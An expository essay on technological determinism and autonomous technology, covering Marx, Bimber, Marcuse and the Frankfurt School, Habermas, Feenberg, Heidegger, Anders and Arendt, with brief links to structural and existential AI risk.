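# Theories of autonomous technology and technological determinism, and what they anticipated about structural AI risk

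## What it means to say that technology is out of control

Technological determinism holds that technology develops by its own logic, that it shapes society more than society shapes it, or both. The closely related idea of autonomous technology is that technical development follows its own course and human purposes no longer direct it. Scholars often credit the term "technological determinism" to the American economist Thorstein Veblen, who died in 1929. The argument is older, and it still tends to start from a remark that Karl Marx published in 1847. From the 1940s on, it attracted philosophers such as Herbert Marcuse and Martin Heidegger, the sociologist Jacques Ellul, the economist John Kenneth Galbraith and the historian Lewis Mumford. They all described, in very different terms, a technical order that people had built and could no longer easily redirect.

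The writers who worried that technology was "out of control" had in mind cases where each device does what its designers intended, yet nobody seems able to decide where the system as a whole is heading. Power stations deliver electricity and factories meet their quotas, so the phrase does not imply a malfunction, as it would for a lorry whose brakes have failed.

The common-sense alternative is the instrumental view, on which technologies are neutral means whose effects depend on the people who use them. Fire can cook food or burn down a house, and on this view a town that wants less arson should deal with its arsonists. The philosopher Andrew Feenberg points out in *Transforming Technology* (2002) that if technology is neutral, its often disturbing social and environmental effects are accidental side effects of progress. Anyone who thinks so will look for the remedy in better users and better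 laws. This seems right for a kitchen knife but is less convincing for tools that people cannot decline to use. Someone who lives ten miles from the nearest shop, on a road without a pavement or a bus, does not choose to use a car the way a cook chooses to use a knife. A defender of the instrumental view can reply that other people, such as planners, voters and road engineers, made the choice earlier and could still reverse it. Much of the later literature depends on whether that reply is true.

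### What drives technical change, and what it does

People who call technology uncontrollable usually conflate the question of what drives technical change with the question of what it does to society. In *Marx and the Machine* (1984), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie named the determinist's answer to each. The thesis of the autonomy of technical change holds that technical change has no social causes. The thesis that machines make history, a phrase he borrowed from the economist Robert Heilbroner, holds that technical change is the most important cause of social change. Determinists like to call technology the "prime mover" of history, and MacKenzie pointed out that the phrase commits them to both claims, since nothing else sets a prime mover in motion.

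A person can hold either thesis without the other. Someone may think that armies and firms decide which machines get built, and that those machines then rearrange everybody's life. Someone else may think that inventions follow one another in an order nobody can alter, but that law, religion and family matter far more to how people live. Evidence for one thesis is therefore not evidence for the other. For example, a historian who shows that the railway transformed the countryside has not shown whether anyone could have stopped the railway or built a different one.

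Defenders of the autonomy thesis argue that it doesn't matter who makes the decisions about technology, because other people in the same posts would have decided in much the same way. They accept that inventors still invent and managers still approve budgets, and they rarely claim that machines have wills. In his essay *Subversive Rationalization*, Feenberg identifies the underlying assumption that technologies have a functional logic of their own, which can be explained without reference to society. An engineer can explain why a gear ratio works without mentioning who owns the factory. Determinists also explain why factories have the gears they have without reference to society, and most critics object to this further step.

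Determinists differ over how strongly technology shapes society. In the essay collection *Does Technology Drive History?* (1994), the historians Merritt Roe Smith and Leo Marx distinguished hard determinism from soft. Hard determinists hold that technology itself causes social change, so once a society has a device, the consequences are inevitable. Soft determinists hold that economic, political and cultural conditions also affect whether people adopt a device and what happens when they do.

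The printing press shows the difference between hard and soft determinism. A hard determinist says the press brought the Reformation. A soft determinist says it made a Reformation much easier, but also points to the early Lutheran leaders who wrote thousands of pamphlets against the papacy and the printers across central Europe who had their own reasons to reprint them. Korean printers used movable metal type before Gutenberg, and no comparable religious upheaval followed, which is a problem for the hard version but not for the soft one. In 1922 the American sociologist William Ogburn proposed another soft variant, the theory of cultural lag, in which major inventions come first and the rest of society has to adjust to them, often after a long delay.

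Soft determinism is easier to defend partly because it claims less. At its weakest, it is the claim that technology matters along with other things, which hardly anyone disputes. In *Organizing and reframing technological determinism*, Paragas and Lin accordingly treat technological determinism and its opposite, the view that society determines technology, as the ends of a continuum. The term "determinist" is also used mostly by critics, and few of the people called determinists chose the label.

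### Three senses of determinism, and one car

Even with these distinctions, two writers who both say that technology determines how people live may mean very different things. Bruce Bimber, a political scientist who contributed to Smith and Leo Marx's collection, found three senses of the claim in the literature, which he called normative, nomological and unintended consequences. We can illustrate all three by asking why many cities spread out over the twentieth century and became hard to live in without a car.

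In the normative sense, technology governs a society because its members have adopted the engineer's standards, especially efficiency and productivity, and have stopped weighing them against political or ethical ones. Suppose a city's traffic department grades each junction by how long drivers wait there, so that widening the road improves the grade. The widenings eventually leave children unable to cross the street, but the council never considers this as a political question because each widening is presented to it as a technical correction. On this account, cars dominate the city because the council habitually judges junctions by drivers' waiting time, and it could break that habit by grading them on something else.

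"Nomological" means law-like. In this sense the laws of nature and the existing state of technique fix what comes next, and societies have to adapt to it whatever their customs. Once engineers had cheap steel, petroleum and the internal-combustion engine, the mass-market car was bound to come, and the spread-out city was bound to come after it, in any country that got that far. What the residents believed or wanted plays no part in the explanation. The claim is bold, and comparison can test it. Houston and Amsterdam have had access to much the same cars for a century and do not look alike. (A defender could answer that the centre of Amsterdam is older than the car, so that the fair comparison is between suburbs.)

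In the unintended-consequences sense, technology is out of control because people cannot foresee what their choices will add up to, even when they choose freely. This sense requires neither captured standards nor iron laws. Early car buyers wanted to travel faster than a horse could take them, not to create smog or close the corner shop. Once enough customers had cars, shopkeepers moved to where parking was cheap, and then neighbours who had never wanted a car needed one to reach the shops.

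The three accounts end with the same city but imply quite different prospects for changing it. On the normative account, people gave up control and can take it back by changing their standards. On the nomological account, they never had control. On the unintended-consequences account, they lost it through poor foresight and the accumulation of separate decisions, so better forecasting might help somewhat and acting together might help more.

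Bimber kept the name "determinism" for the nomological sense alone, and there is a good case for doing so. The normative account puts the cause in people's values rather than in technology. Unintended consequences follow from laws and wars as well as from machines, and an outcome that nobody foresaw is not necessarily inevitable. Writers on technology often move from "nobody intended this" to "nobody could have prevented this", but the second claim needs a further premise.

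### The hand-mill and the steam-mill

Marx made his remark in *The Poverty of Philosophy* (1847), a polemic against the French socialist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon, whom he accused of treating economic categories as timeless ideas. Marx argued that people produce their social relations just as they produce cloth and linen, and that when they acquire new productive forces they change how they earn a living and, with it, all their social relations. "The hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord", he wrote, and the steam-mill "society with the industrial capitalist". Smith credits this remark with launching the modern debate on determinism, and Heilbroner printed it under the title of *Do Machines Make History?* (1967) and took his question from it.

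Read alone, the sentence expresses hard determinism, with each machine producing one kind of society. It is doubtful as history. MacKenzie cites work by the medievalist Marc Bloch suggesting that feudal lords tried to suppress hand-mills in favor of central water-mills, where they could collect dues from everyone who came to grind. If Bloch is right, the hand-mill did not produce feudal lords, because they already existed and were choosing the mill that suited them.

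Scholars also dispute whether Marx meant the sentence literally, and much of that dispute is about what he meant by "productive forces". In a preface of 1859, Marx wrote that relations of production correspond to a given stage in the development of the material forces of production, and that an era of social revolution begins when the forces outgrow the relations. The Bolshevik theorist Nikolai Bukharin took the productive forces to be technology, which would mean that machines make history. Most other readers have found this interpretation hard to defend. William Shaw, who defended the determinist reading in *The Handmill Gives You the Feudal Lord* (1979), granted that Marx also counted labour-power, skill and experience among the productive forces, and so conceded that "technological determinism" was a slight misnomer. MacKenzie thought this concession undermined the determinist reading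 itself, not just its name. Marx held that human work is conscious and purposeful, so if such work is one of the forces that move history, people make history at least as much as machines do.

The verb "determine" is also ambiguous. MacKenzie borrows a point from the critic Raymond Williams, who noticed that the word can mean to compel, as an outside authority does, or to set limits, as when a lease determines on a certain date. In the second sense, productive forces set limits within which people act, and people can push against those limits. The philosopher G. A. Cohen offered another reading in 1978. He took Marx to be giving functional explanations, in which a society has the economic structure it has because that structure gives the productive forces the most room to grow. In Cohen's version the forces still determine the structure, but they do so through its usefulness for their growth.

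The best evidence against a simple reading comes a few pages later in the same book, where Marx calls machinery "merely a productive force", no more an economic category than the ox that pulls the plough. His account of how the modern workshop came about hardly mentions machines. Merchants accumulated capital, helped by precious metals from America, and trade reached the East Indies by way of the Cape of Good Hope. Feudal lords disbanded their retinues, and landowners who turned fields into pasture drove peasants off the land and into the towns. He dates machinery in the proper sense to the end of the eighteenth century, long after these changes had begun. He does think that tools matter, and says that the hand-mill presupposes a different division of labour from the steam-mill. But he thinks the influence runs both ways, because each large invention deepens the division of labour, which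 in turn prompts further inventions.

Scholars have not settled the matter. Peter Stillman, in *Marx Myths and Legends*, calls economic determinism in Marx a myth. MacKenzie draws on the long discussion of machinery in *Capital* to conclude that Marx thought social relations shaped the technology of large-scale industry, rather than the reverse. That seems the better-supported reading of Marx's views about machines, though the 1859 preface is hard to reconcile with it. The famous sentence addresses only one of the two questions, since it concerns what a mill does to a society and not why anyone built a steam-mill. Even taken literally, it does not justify calling technology autonomous.

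### Structural risk, and three questions for any theory

Researchers who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) had long divided them into misuse, where a person uses an AI system to do harm, and accident, where a system behaves in ways that nobody intended. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) added a third category, structural risk, which arises from how AI changes incentives and institutions. This kind of risk can lead to harm even when every system works as intended and nobody means to do harm. Its distinguishing feature is that changing any one agent's behaviour would leave the danger about the same.

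In judging any theory of this kind, it helps to ask first what has escaped control. It might be a single system such as an electricity grid, the pace of invention, or the direction of a whole society, and an argument that one has escaped control does not show that the others have. It also helps to ask by what mechanism this happened. "Technology has a momentum of its own" describes an impression, and an explanation has to include who does what, under which pressures, and why they would find it hard to stop. In the story of the car, the mechanism was shopkeepers following their customers to cheap parking.

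The last question is what evidence would count against the theory. A society that kept the hand-mill without the lord would contradict the hand-mill sentence, taken literally, and so would a lord who fought the hand-mill, as Bloch's lords apparently did. Other claims are harder to test. If a writer treats every device that people adopt as proof of technology's power and every device that they refuse as a mere delay, no history of mills or cars could count against the claim.

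## Marcuse and the Frankfurt School on technological rationality, 1941–1968

People can lose control of technology by adopting its standards, as the traffic department did when it graded junctions by drivers' waiting time. The Frankfurt School developed the fullest theory of how this happens. It was a group of philosophers and social scientists around the Institute of Social Research in Frankfurt. The Gestapo seized the institute's building in 1933, and Max Horkheimer, the director, moved the institute to New York a year later. The group drew heavily on Marx, but by the 1940s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Max Horkheimer*, they had largely lost confidence that the oppressed classes would change society. They wanted to know why so few people resisted.

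### Reasoning about means and reasoning about ends

In *Eclipse of Reason* (1947), Horkheimer starts from the ordinary view that reasonable things are useful things. He calls this kind of reason subjective reason, the ability to calculate probabilities and so fit the right means to a given end. It can assess an end only as a means to something else. An engineer can use it to find the cheapest way to flood a valley for a reservoir. To decide whether the reservoir is worth the loss of the village in the valley, she has to bring in a further purpose, such as cheap electricity, which raises the same question. Horkheimer contrasts this with objective reason, which he finds in Plato, Aristotle and the German idealists. They assumed that the world has a rational order against which people can judge their purposes as well as their methods. Subjective reason is now better known as instrumental reason,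 after the title of the book's German edition.

Horkheimer credited subjective reason with dissolving superstition, but thought it had then dissolved the grounds for believing in justice or equality. If a powerful economic group finds it useful to set up a dictatorship, someone limited to subjective reason can object only that the plan may backfire. Such reasoning is useful to any employer, and Horkheimer remarked in *End of Reason* that it is as indispensable in modern war as it has always been in business.

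Horkheimer's diagnosis of the present is more convincing than his history. Aristotle reasoned about ends and still defended slavery, so believing in objective reason does not protect against tyranny either. Horkheimer conceded that reason had never really directed social reality.

In *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, a 1944 typescript published as a book in 1947, Adorno and Horkheimer argued that mastery of nature turns into mastery of people. To survive, people learn to treat the natural world as material that they can measure and use. This takes discipline, so they must also suppress their own impulses, which Adorno and Horkheimer, following Freud, called inner nature. Large projects need many workers, and whoever plans the work comes to treat other people as material too. The book illustrates this with the Sirens episode in the *Odyssey*. Odysseus wants to hear the song without being wrecked,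 so he has his crew tie him to the mast and stops the rowers' ears with wax. He gets past the danger by restraining himself and keeping his men at the oars.

Mastering nature probably doesn't have to lead to mastering people. Vaccinating children controls a part of nature without enslaving anyone, and slave-owners ruled people for thousands of years with very little engineering. Adorno and Horkheimer can account for this long history of slavery because they trace the pattern back to ancient myth, but a pattern that old doesn't explain what modern machinery changed. Their book is less hopeless than its reputation suggests. The Institute for Social Ecology's *Redeeming Reason* (1998) stresses their stated aim of preparing a positive idea of enlightenment and freeing it from "blind domination".

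### The driver and the highway

Herbert Marcuse, a colleague of Horkheimer's who had studied under Martin Heidegger, gave a more concrete account of the modern case. In *Some Social Implications of Modern Technology*, Marcuse (1941) asked why people comply with an industrial order when nobody is forcing them to. His answer begins with what he called individualistic rationality. The middle-class revolutionaries of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries held that each person could work out by independent thought how to live, and could criticize society when it got in the way. This ideal required an economy in which a person's living depended largely on his own work and judgement, as a small manufacturer's did.

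Competition destroyed that economy, as the most mechanized firms won and giant enterprises took control of weaker competitors. Marcuse quotes Veblen's observation that a technical advantage gained by one competitor becomes a necessity for all the others, "on pain of defeat". As independent producers became employees, they had to meet standards set by others and were free only to choose the best means to a goal that was not theirs. The habit of judging society by one's own reason gave way to what Marcuse called technological rationality, a standard by which only what fits the existing apparatus is sensible. He used "apparatus" to mean the machinery of industry, transport and communication, and the organizations that run it.

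Marcuse's example is a man who drives to a distant place and picks his route from a highway map. Towns, lakes and mountains have become obstacles to bypass. Engineers have put the parking spaces where the view is widest, and advertisers have put up billboards suggesting where to stop for a drink. Others have done his thinking for him, Marcuse writes, "and perhaps for the better". The driver is safe and comfortable and gets what he wants. If he insisted on finding his own way, he would arrive late and look like a crank. He complies because it is the intelligent thing to do, and every other driver has the same reason.

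The example fits the theory imperfectly, because the driver chose his destination and gave up only the route, while the factory worker has lost the choice of goal and keeps some choice of means. Marcuse could reply that drivers gradually stop wanting to go to places without a highway exit. The political theorist Langdon Winner later used the term "reverse adaptation" for this kind of adjustment, in which people fit their ends to the available means.

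Marcuse saw the same compliance in disputes at work. Frederick Taylor, the American engineer who founded scientific management, promised to replace "the rule of force and opinion" in the workshop with a government of fact and law. A manager and a workman who disagreed about a day's work would settle the matter by measurement. Marcuse thought this made the employer's power look like a scientific finding. Trade unions offered less of an alternative than they once had. To bargain with large firms, workers had built large organizations, whose officials had positions to protect. Soon after the First World War, Veblen had described the American Federation of Labor as one more vested interest.

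### Comfort and false needs

Twenty-three years later, in a far richer America, Marcuse argued in *One-Dimensional Man* (1964) that comfort had largely replaced discipline. A society is one-dimensional when it has lost the contrast between what it is and what it could be, so its members can no longer use that contrast to criticize it.

Marcuse explained the loss through "false needs", which particular social interests impose on people and which perpetuate "toil, aggressiveness, misery, and injustice". He included most of the desire to relax, have fun and consume as advertisements recommend. Such a need is false because of where it came from and what it keeps in place, even if people feel it is entirely their own and greatly enjoy satisfying it. He accepted without qualification only the vital needs for food, clothing and housing, at whatever standard the society can reach.

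Opposition then fades without anyone suppressing it. A worker who watches the same television programme and visits the same resorts as his boss has something to lose, and has come to want what the existing order supplies. Marcuse called this a good way of life, "much better than before", and thought that was why so few people looked for a different one. To critics who said he overrated television's influence, he replied that people had these habits of mind long before they bought a set.

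### A complaint about wages

Marcuse argued that language narrows in the same way. He took his model from operationalism, the physicist Percy Bridgman's doctrine that a concept means only the operations used to measure it. For Bridgman, "length" means the procedure for measuring it, such as using a ruler. The rule is useful in a laboratory, but Marcuse objected to its spread into politics, where people came to define "freedom" by the institutions they already had, such as elections and free enterprise in the West. Someone who uses the word that way can't ask whether a country with elections and free enterprise is free. Marcuse also collected phrases that join things he thought nobody should be able to join calmly, such as "clean bomb" and an advertisement for a "Luxury Fall-Out Shelter".

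His most careful example comes from the Hawthorne Works, a Western Electric factory near Chicago where researchers interviewed employees in the 1920s and 1930s about their complaints. The researchers found statements such as "wages are too low" too vague to act on, and looked for the particular facts behind each one. One worker said the piece rates on his job were too low, and his interviewer learned that his wife was in hospital and that he was worried about the doctor's bills. The researchers concluded that his real complaint was that his present earnings did not cover his present debts.

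Marcuse thought this translation changed what the complaint was about. "Wages are too low" concerns wage-earners in general and raises the question of how a company, or a whole economy, divides its income, while "This man cannot pay his wife's doctor" concerns one household, and a manager can deal with it by arranging a loan. The researchers had not lied, and the worker may well have been glad of the help. But if a hundred workers complain about pay and an interviewer finds a hundred private troubles, nobody will consider whether the pay is too low. This seems to be Marcuse's best evidence, because readers can compare what the complaint meant before and after the restatement, and can check whether the general version was true by looking at wages.

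### Whose domination, and which machines

Marcuse wrote that the efficiency of the apparatus hides "the particular interests that organize the apparatus"; he did not think that machines themselves ruled people. In 1941 he had rejected the theory that managers were becoming a new ruling class, arguing that they served the owners of capital or were owners themselves. He also cited Marx's sentence about the hand-mill and noted that Marxian theory corrects it by making the social mode of production, not technics, the basic historical factor. His theory therefore attributes technical change to social causes, contrary to the autonomy thesis.

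Marcuse did not oppose technology. In his 1941 essay, he argued that hostility to machines helps authoritarians because it teaches people to distrust tools that could free them. Nazi Germany had shown that a highly efficient economy could serve terror and scarcity, but he held that the same techniques could serve liberty and abundance. He also argued that machines had made many jobs so standard that most people could learn them, so the gap between experts and everyone else depended more on power than on ability. In 1964 he still held that fully automating necessary labour would give people free time in which to shape their own lives. He even thought that unions were holding back technical progress by opposing automation, though they had good reason to oppose it when no new jobs replaced those lost.

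By then, though, Marcuse had become less sure that technology was neutral. He granted that a computer can serve a capitalist or a socialist administration equally well, but added that once people produce nearly everything by technical means, those means shape a whole culture. He also argued that modern science had rested from the start on a view of nature as material for control. Feenberg, in *An Ambiguous Critique of Technology*, takes Marcuse's basic claim to be that the machine makes new types of suppression possible. Automation built on such a basis seems unlikely to free anyone unless people first redesign it, and Marcuse said little about how they would.

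### Who decides which needs are false?

Marcuse raised this objection himself, asking what "tribunal" could claim the authority to decide. He answered that no tribunal could justly decide for individuals. They must decide for themselves, but only "if and when they are free to give their own answer". While others manipulate them, their answer does not count as their own.

This leaves nobody who can now decide which needs are false. It also protects the theory from evidence, since Marcuse can attribute workers' contentment to manipulation and treat their discontent as confirmation that they are miserable. He would do better with a narrower claim based on people's own judgements. People sometimes give up a purchase or a habit and find that they don't miss it, or discover that they wanted it only because everyone nearby had it. Researchers could look for such judgements, which would support a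 much shorter list of false needs than Marcuse's, and probably a different list for each person.

The claim that society absorbs opposition is easier to test, and its strong form fared badly. Within four years of the book's publication, students and workers were in revolt in Paris, and the American student left had made Marcuse one of its favourite authors. A defender can point out that the revolts did not replace the system and that advertisers were soon using the rebels' slogans to sell goods. But if the revolts' failure and the advertisers' success both count as confirmation, it is unclear what would refute the claim.

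### Habermas on work and Feenberg on design

Marcuse had written that in a peaceful society scientists would arrive at "essentially different concepts of nature" and establish different facts. He denied wanting to return to pre-modern physics and credited modern science with far greater objective validity than anything before it. Jürgen Habermas, a younger member of the School, attacked the idea of a different science in *Technology and Science as "Ideology"* (1968), an essay he dedicated to Marcuse on Marcuse's seventieth birthday.

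Habermas distinguished two kinds of action. Work aims at success under technical rules, and an engineer who gets those rules wrong may build a bridge that sags. Interaction follows shared norms, which people understand through language and hold one another to, so if someone breaks a promise, other people will think he has done wrong. Habermas placed technology under work. Following the anthropologist Arnold Gehlen, he described its history as people handing over their bodily functions to devices, first the limbs, then muscular energy, the senses and finally the brain. He saw no other technology for people to switch to as long as they have to work to stay alive. In his view, Marcuse's hope of treating nature as a partner took an attitude that belongs to interaction between people and applied it to nature.

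Habermas thought the problem was instead that governments had begun to present political questions as technical problems for experts, and that citizens had stopped discussing how they wanted to live. Open public discussion might change that, but a different physics would not. The sociologist Ben Agger defended Marcuse as the more faithful Marxist of the two and thought that Habermas's position led only to political reform. Agger may be right, but that doesn't show that a different science is possible.

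Habermas's distinction explains the Hawthorne case well, because the researchers treated a dispute about fairness as a fault to repair. Its weakness is that it treats technology as neutral within its own sphere, which is close to the instrumental view. Feenberg, who studied under Marcuse, objects to this. Technical rules can exclude bridge designs that would collapse, but several workable designs usually remain, and someone chooses among them with particular users, costs and habits in mind. Feenberg therefore thinks the real issue is which of the possible technologies people choose, and that they can change a design without waiting for a new science.

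One of Feenberg's cases is the Minitel, a small terminal that the French telephone company gave its subscribers in the early 1980s for looking up telephone numbers and consulting databases. Hackers found a way to send messages to other users, service operators copied the idea, and chatting with strangers soon became one of the network's main uses. The telephone company had little reason to stop this because it charged for time on the line. Steamboat boilers, another of his examples, were a harder case because safer ones cost the owners money. Boilers kept exploding and killing passengers for decades while the owners resisted regulation, until Congress imposed stricter standards in 1852.

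## Heidegger on enframing, 1949–1976

Congress could make steamboat boilers safer by imposing a standard, but Martin Heidegger, Marcuse's former teacher, thought that no standard could fix the trouble with modern technology. He first presented this view in December 1949, in four lectures to a club in Bremen, and reworked the second lecture into *The Question Concerning Technology*, an essay he published in 1954.

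The essay starts from the instrumental view that technology is a means to human ends. Heidegger accepts that this is as true of a radar station as of a weather vane, but he argues that a correct statement about a thing can still miss what the thing is. To find what this one misses, he asks what a means is. A means brings something about, so it is a kind of cause, and philosophers since Aristotle have counted four kinds. In Heidegger's example of a silver chalice for a religious rite, they are the silver, the shape, the rite and the silversmith. Modern readers take the silversmith for the real cause because he produces the chalice. Heidegger claims that the Greeks held all four jointly responsible for letting the chalice appear as what it is. On this account, making something is a way of bringing it into view, which he calls revealing, and technology is a way in which things appear to people.

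Heidegger supports this with the Greek word *techne*, which covered the fine arts as well as the crafts and was linked with a word for knowledge by Greek writers up to Plato. The history of a word is weak evidence about modern technology such as power stations, but the claim can stand without it, because anyone who makes something must already see the material as something. For example, a carpenter sees planks in an oak that a child sees as a place to climb.

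### The river and the forester

According to Heidegger, modern technology shows things as "standing-reserve", stock kept ready for people to use when they want it. An old windmill turned when the wind blew and stored no energy, and a peasant sowed grain and left it to grow. A mining company, by contrast, stockpiles coal so that the sun's warmth stored in it is ready to make steam and drive a factory.

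Heidegger's main example is a hydroelectric plant on the Rhine. An old wooden bridge had joined the banks for hundreds of years and left the river as it was. The plant's engineers dammed the river and made it part of the plant, and Heidegger says that the Rhine is now a supplier of water power. He grants that it may still be a river in a landscape, but only as a sight on call for tour groups sent there by the vacation industry.

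Heidegger thinks people are treated as stock too. His example is a forester who measures felled timber and walks the same paths as his grandfather did, but now works to the demands of the lumber industry, "whether he knows it or not". Paper mills need cellulose, publishers need paper, and their newspapers and magazines supply the public with ready-made opinions. Heidegger also cites talk of "human resources" and of the supply of patients for a clinic. But he doesn't think the forester can ever become mere stock, because the forester takes part in the ordering.

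Marcuse could have told much the same story about the forester, and he would have explained it by the timber company's pursuit of profit. Heidegger also mentions profit, but he treats it as another symptom of enframing rather than the cause.

### Nobody's decision

Enframing is Heidegger's name for the way of seeing in which everything appears as a resource for people to order and use. The German word, *Gestell*, ordinarily means a rack or a frame. People dam rivers and fell trees, but in Heidegger's view they don't control how things appear to them in the first place. He says that ever since Plato's time, real things have appeared in the light of Ideas, the unchanging forms that particular things copy, and that Plato responded to this rather than bringing it about. An engineer can decide what to do with a river, but only after it has appeared to her as a resource.

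This is a good argument that no individual chooses her own starting point, but it doesn't show that people together cannot change it. Nobody chooses a native language, yet its speakers alter it over generations, and governments have sometimes reformed one on purpose.

If Heidegger is right, better management cannot cure enframing, because managing things better is itself enframing. Suppose an official decides that the Rhine has too many dams. She weighs the lost fish and visitors against the electricity and has one dam removed. She may do a lot of good, but she has still treated the river as stock. Heidegger observes that the more technology threatens to slip from people's control, the more urgently they want to master it. In the last of the Bremen lectures, which appeared in English as *The Turning* (1977), he says that technology still appears to be a means under human control, although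 in truth people now have to assist it.

Heidegger denied that this made him a fatalist. He calls enframing a "destining", a path on which people find themselves, and says it never compels them. Of Bimber's three senses of determinism, the normative one is closest to this view. But it leaves a council free to adopt a different standard, and Heidegger offers no comparable way to change course.

### The danger, and how to live with it

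Heidegger insists that the threat comes primarily from enframing, not from lethal machines. He argues that people who see everything as stock come close to counting as stock themselves, while believing they are lords of the earth. Enframing also drives out every other way things could appear, and hides the fact that it is only one way among several.

He put this more plainly in October 1955, in a speech in his home town of Messkirch in honour of the composer Conradin Kreutzer. Nature, he said, had become a gigantic petrol station. He distinguished calculative thinking, which plans, organizes and calculates results, from meditative thinking, which considers what things mean. He thought both were necessary, but that people might come to practise only the first. He considered this a far greater danger than a third world war, and one that would threaten precisely when the danger of war had gone.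 That ranking is hard to accept, because a war that killed everyone would also end meditative thinking. But it shows that he was worried about a world in which technology works and has solved the problems people wanted it to solve.

Heidegger took some hope from a line by the poet Friedrich Hölderlin, that where danger is, "the saving power" grows also. He seems to reason that recognizing enframing already partly frees a person from it. Someone who notices that rivers now appear only as stock also sees that things can appear in more than one way, and that she did not invent these ways. He thought art might help, because the Greeks once used the word *techne* for art as well, but he said no one could tell whether it would.

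In the Messkirch speech he gave more practical advice, which he called releasement (*Gelassenheit*), a word that the medieval mystic Meister Eckhart had used for letting the world go. He said people should say yes to using technical devices and no to being dominated by them, so that they could put any device down at any time. A family might own a television, for example, without arranging its evenings around the programmes. Releasement could change how people live with technology, but he did not expect it to change how technology develops. In the same speech he said that no group of statesmen, scientists or industrialists could brake or direct the history of the atomic age.

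By 1966 Heidegger sounded gloomier. That September he gave an interview to Rudolf Augstein and Georg Wolff of *Der Spiegel*, on condition that they not publish it until after his death. It appeared on 31 May 1976, five days after he died. The interviewers had come largely to ask about his politics, since he had been a member of the Nazi Party from 1933 to 1945. On technology, he told them that everything was functioning, and that he found this uncanny because the functioning only led to more functioning. He said philosophy could not directly change the state of the world. "Only a god can save us", he said, and people could at most prepare for the god's arrival or absence. He also said he did not know which political system suited a technological age and was not convinced that it was democracy.

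### Anders and Arendt

Two of Heidegger's former students, both Jewish refugees from Nazi Germany, gave related accounts that assign people a larger role. Günther Anders argued in *The Obsolescence of Man* (1956) that people can make far more than they can imagine, feel or answer for. An air crew can destroy a city in an afternoon. Its members could mourn one dead person, or perhaps ten, but nobody can mourn a hundred thousand in proportion. Anders called this the Promethean gap and thought it widened as work became more divided, because someone who makes one component need never picture what the finished weapon will do. Because his claim is about human capacities, psychologists can test it by asking whether people's concern rises in proportion to the number of victims.

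In *The Human Condition* (1958), Hannah Arendt separated action from making. A carpenter who makes a table knows when it is finished and can smash it if it turns out badly. Someone who acts among other people, by founding a party or starting a quarrel, sets off a process that others carry on and that nobody can fully predict or take back. Arendt thought modern scientists had begun to act into nature in the same way, by starting processes such as nuclear chain reactions that would not otherwise occur on earth. She held that forgiveness and promises make action between people bearable, but neither has any effect on radioactive fallout.

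Both accounts explain how people can lose control without any change in how rivers appear to them. Hecker's Cambridge dissertation, *Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being* (2018), discussed all three writers alongside the study of existential risk, meaning threats of human extinction or of permanent and drastic damage to humanity's prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the concept in the early 2000s. The field attracted astronomers, lawyers and computer scientists but few historians or political theorists, and some of its leading figures believed that almost no one else shared their concerns. In 2009 Bostrom counted three serious recent books and one major paper on the subject.

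Hecker thinks this count overlooks a long discussion of technology and human agency. He argues that existential risk researchers treat humanity's future as a technological optimization problem and measure possible futures by what is technically possible. A Heideggerian would call such research another case of technological behaviour. Hecker finds the older questions most pressing in fears about artificial intelligence, the subject of his last chapter. He seems right that this history has been neglected. But reading Heidegger may not help anyone prevent a pandemic, and Hecker allows that history and political theory may not suit such practical purposes.

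### One essence for every technology

Many philosophers of technology object that Heidegger ascribes a single essence to devices that have little in common. Don Ihde complained that Heidegger's analysis is the same for every technology. Peter-Paul Verbeek objected that Heidegger studies the conditions that make devices possible, and so never examines what a particular device does, such as how an ultrasound scanner affects the decisions of expectant parents. Feenberg, whose theory treats design as a matter of social choice, added that someone who sees only enframing cannot tell a better technology from a worse one.

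Heidegger says that enframing is "never" an essence in the sense of a genus, the way treeness covers oaks and beeches, so neither a steam turbine nor a radio transmitter is a kind of enframing. He uses "essence" as people do when they speak of the essence of a state, meaning the way it holds sway and runs its affairs. This rebuts the charge that he misclassified the machines, but it still leaves him nothing to say about how one machine differs from another. The line between old and new technology is also less sharp than his windmill example suggests. Medieval millers dammed streams into millponds to have water on call for grinding.

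The worst consequence of Heidegger's theory appears in the 1949 Bremen lectures, where his passage on farming calls mechanized agriculture "in essence the same" as the production of corpses in the gas chambers (translated in *Bremen and Freiburg Lectures*, 2012). He left the sentence out of the 1954 essay, as Bruce Heinly pointed out in an exchange with Gordon in the *New York Review of Books*. In *Industrial agriculture and concentration camps or the will and evil* (2014), Tere Vadén objects that the genocide of the Jews disappears here into a general story about the West's forgetting of Being, though he also thinks the passage sums up Heidegger's view of technology well. Mechanized farming and the gas chambers may both involve treating something as raw material, but a concept of essence that makes them the same leaves out most of what matters about either.

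Hubert Dreyfus gave the best-known defence in *Heidegger on gaining a free relation to technology* (1997). He argues that Heidegger's subject was the understanding of being, the shared background of practices that settles what counts as a thing or a person. On this reading, Heidegger was neither leading a reactionary revolt against machines nor proposing a way to control them. To illustrate different understandings of being, Dreyfus contrasts a styrofoam cup, which keeps a drink hot and which people throw away after use, with a Japanese porcelain teacup, which keeps it hot less well but which a family preserves for generations. In Japan the two exist side by side, and a television may share a shelf with the household gods. Dreyfus concludes that people can have the devices without the technological understanding of being.

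Dreyfus's reading makes Heidegger more reasonable and counters the view that he was an enemy of machines. But it also supports part of Feenberg's point. If a family can keep both its television and its gods, the outcome depends on what the family does, and a theorist would want to know why some families keep their gods and others don't.

### What a test would look like

Heidegger does not say what causes enframing. He writes that a way of revealing comes about suddenly and "inexplicably to all thinking". Ellul, by contrast, traced modern technique to a coincidence of historical circumstances, a claim historians can check. The accounts of Marcuse's competing firms and of the shopkeepers who followed their customers to cheap parking also explain events by people's motives. Heidegger offers no such explanation, apart from his remark about profit in the lumber industry, which he does not pursue.

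Heidegger argues that the essence of technology came before modern physics and was already at work in it, though hidden. He accepts that mathematical physics began in the seventeenth century and machine power only in the second half of the eighteenth, which makes technology look like the application of an existing science. But because he places the essence of technology before both, no discovery about the order of events could contradict him. In the Messkirch speech he did make a testable forecast, that atomic power would, within the foreseeable future, secure the world's energy needs for ever. It has not done so, but this does not count against his theory, which did not depend on the forecast.

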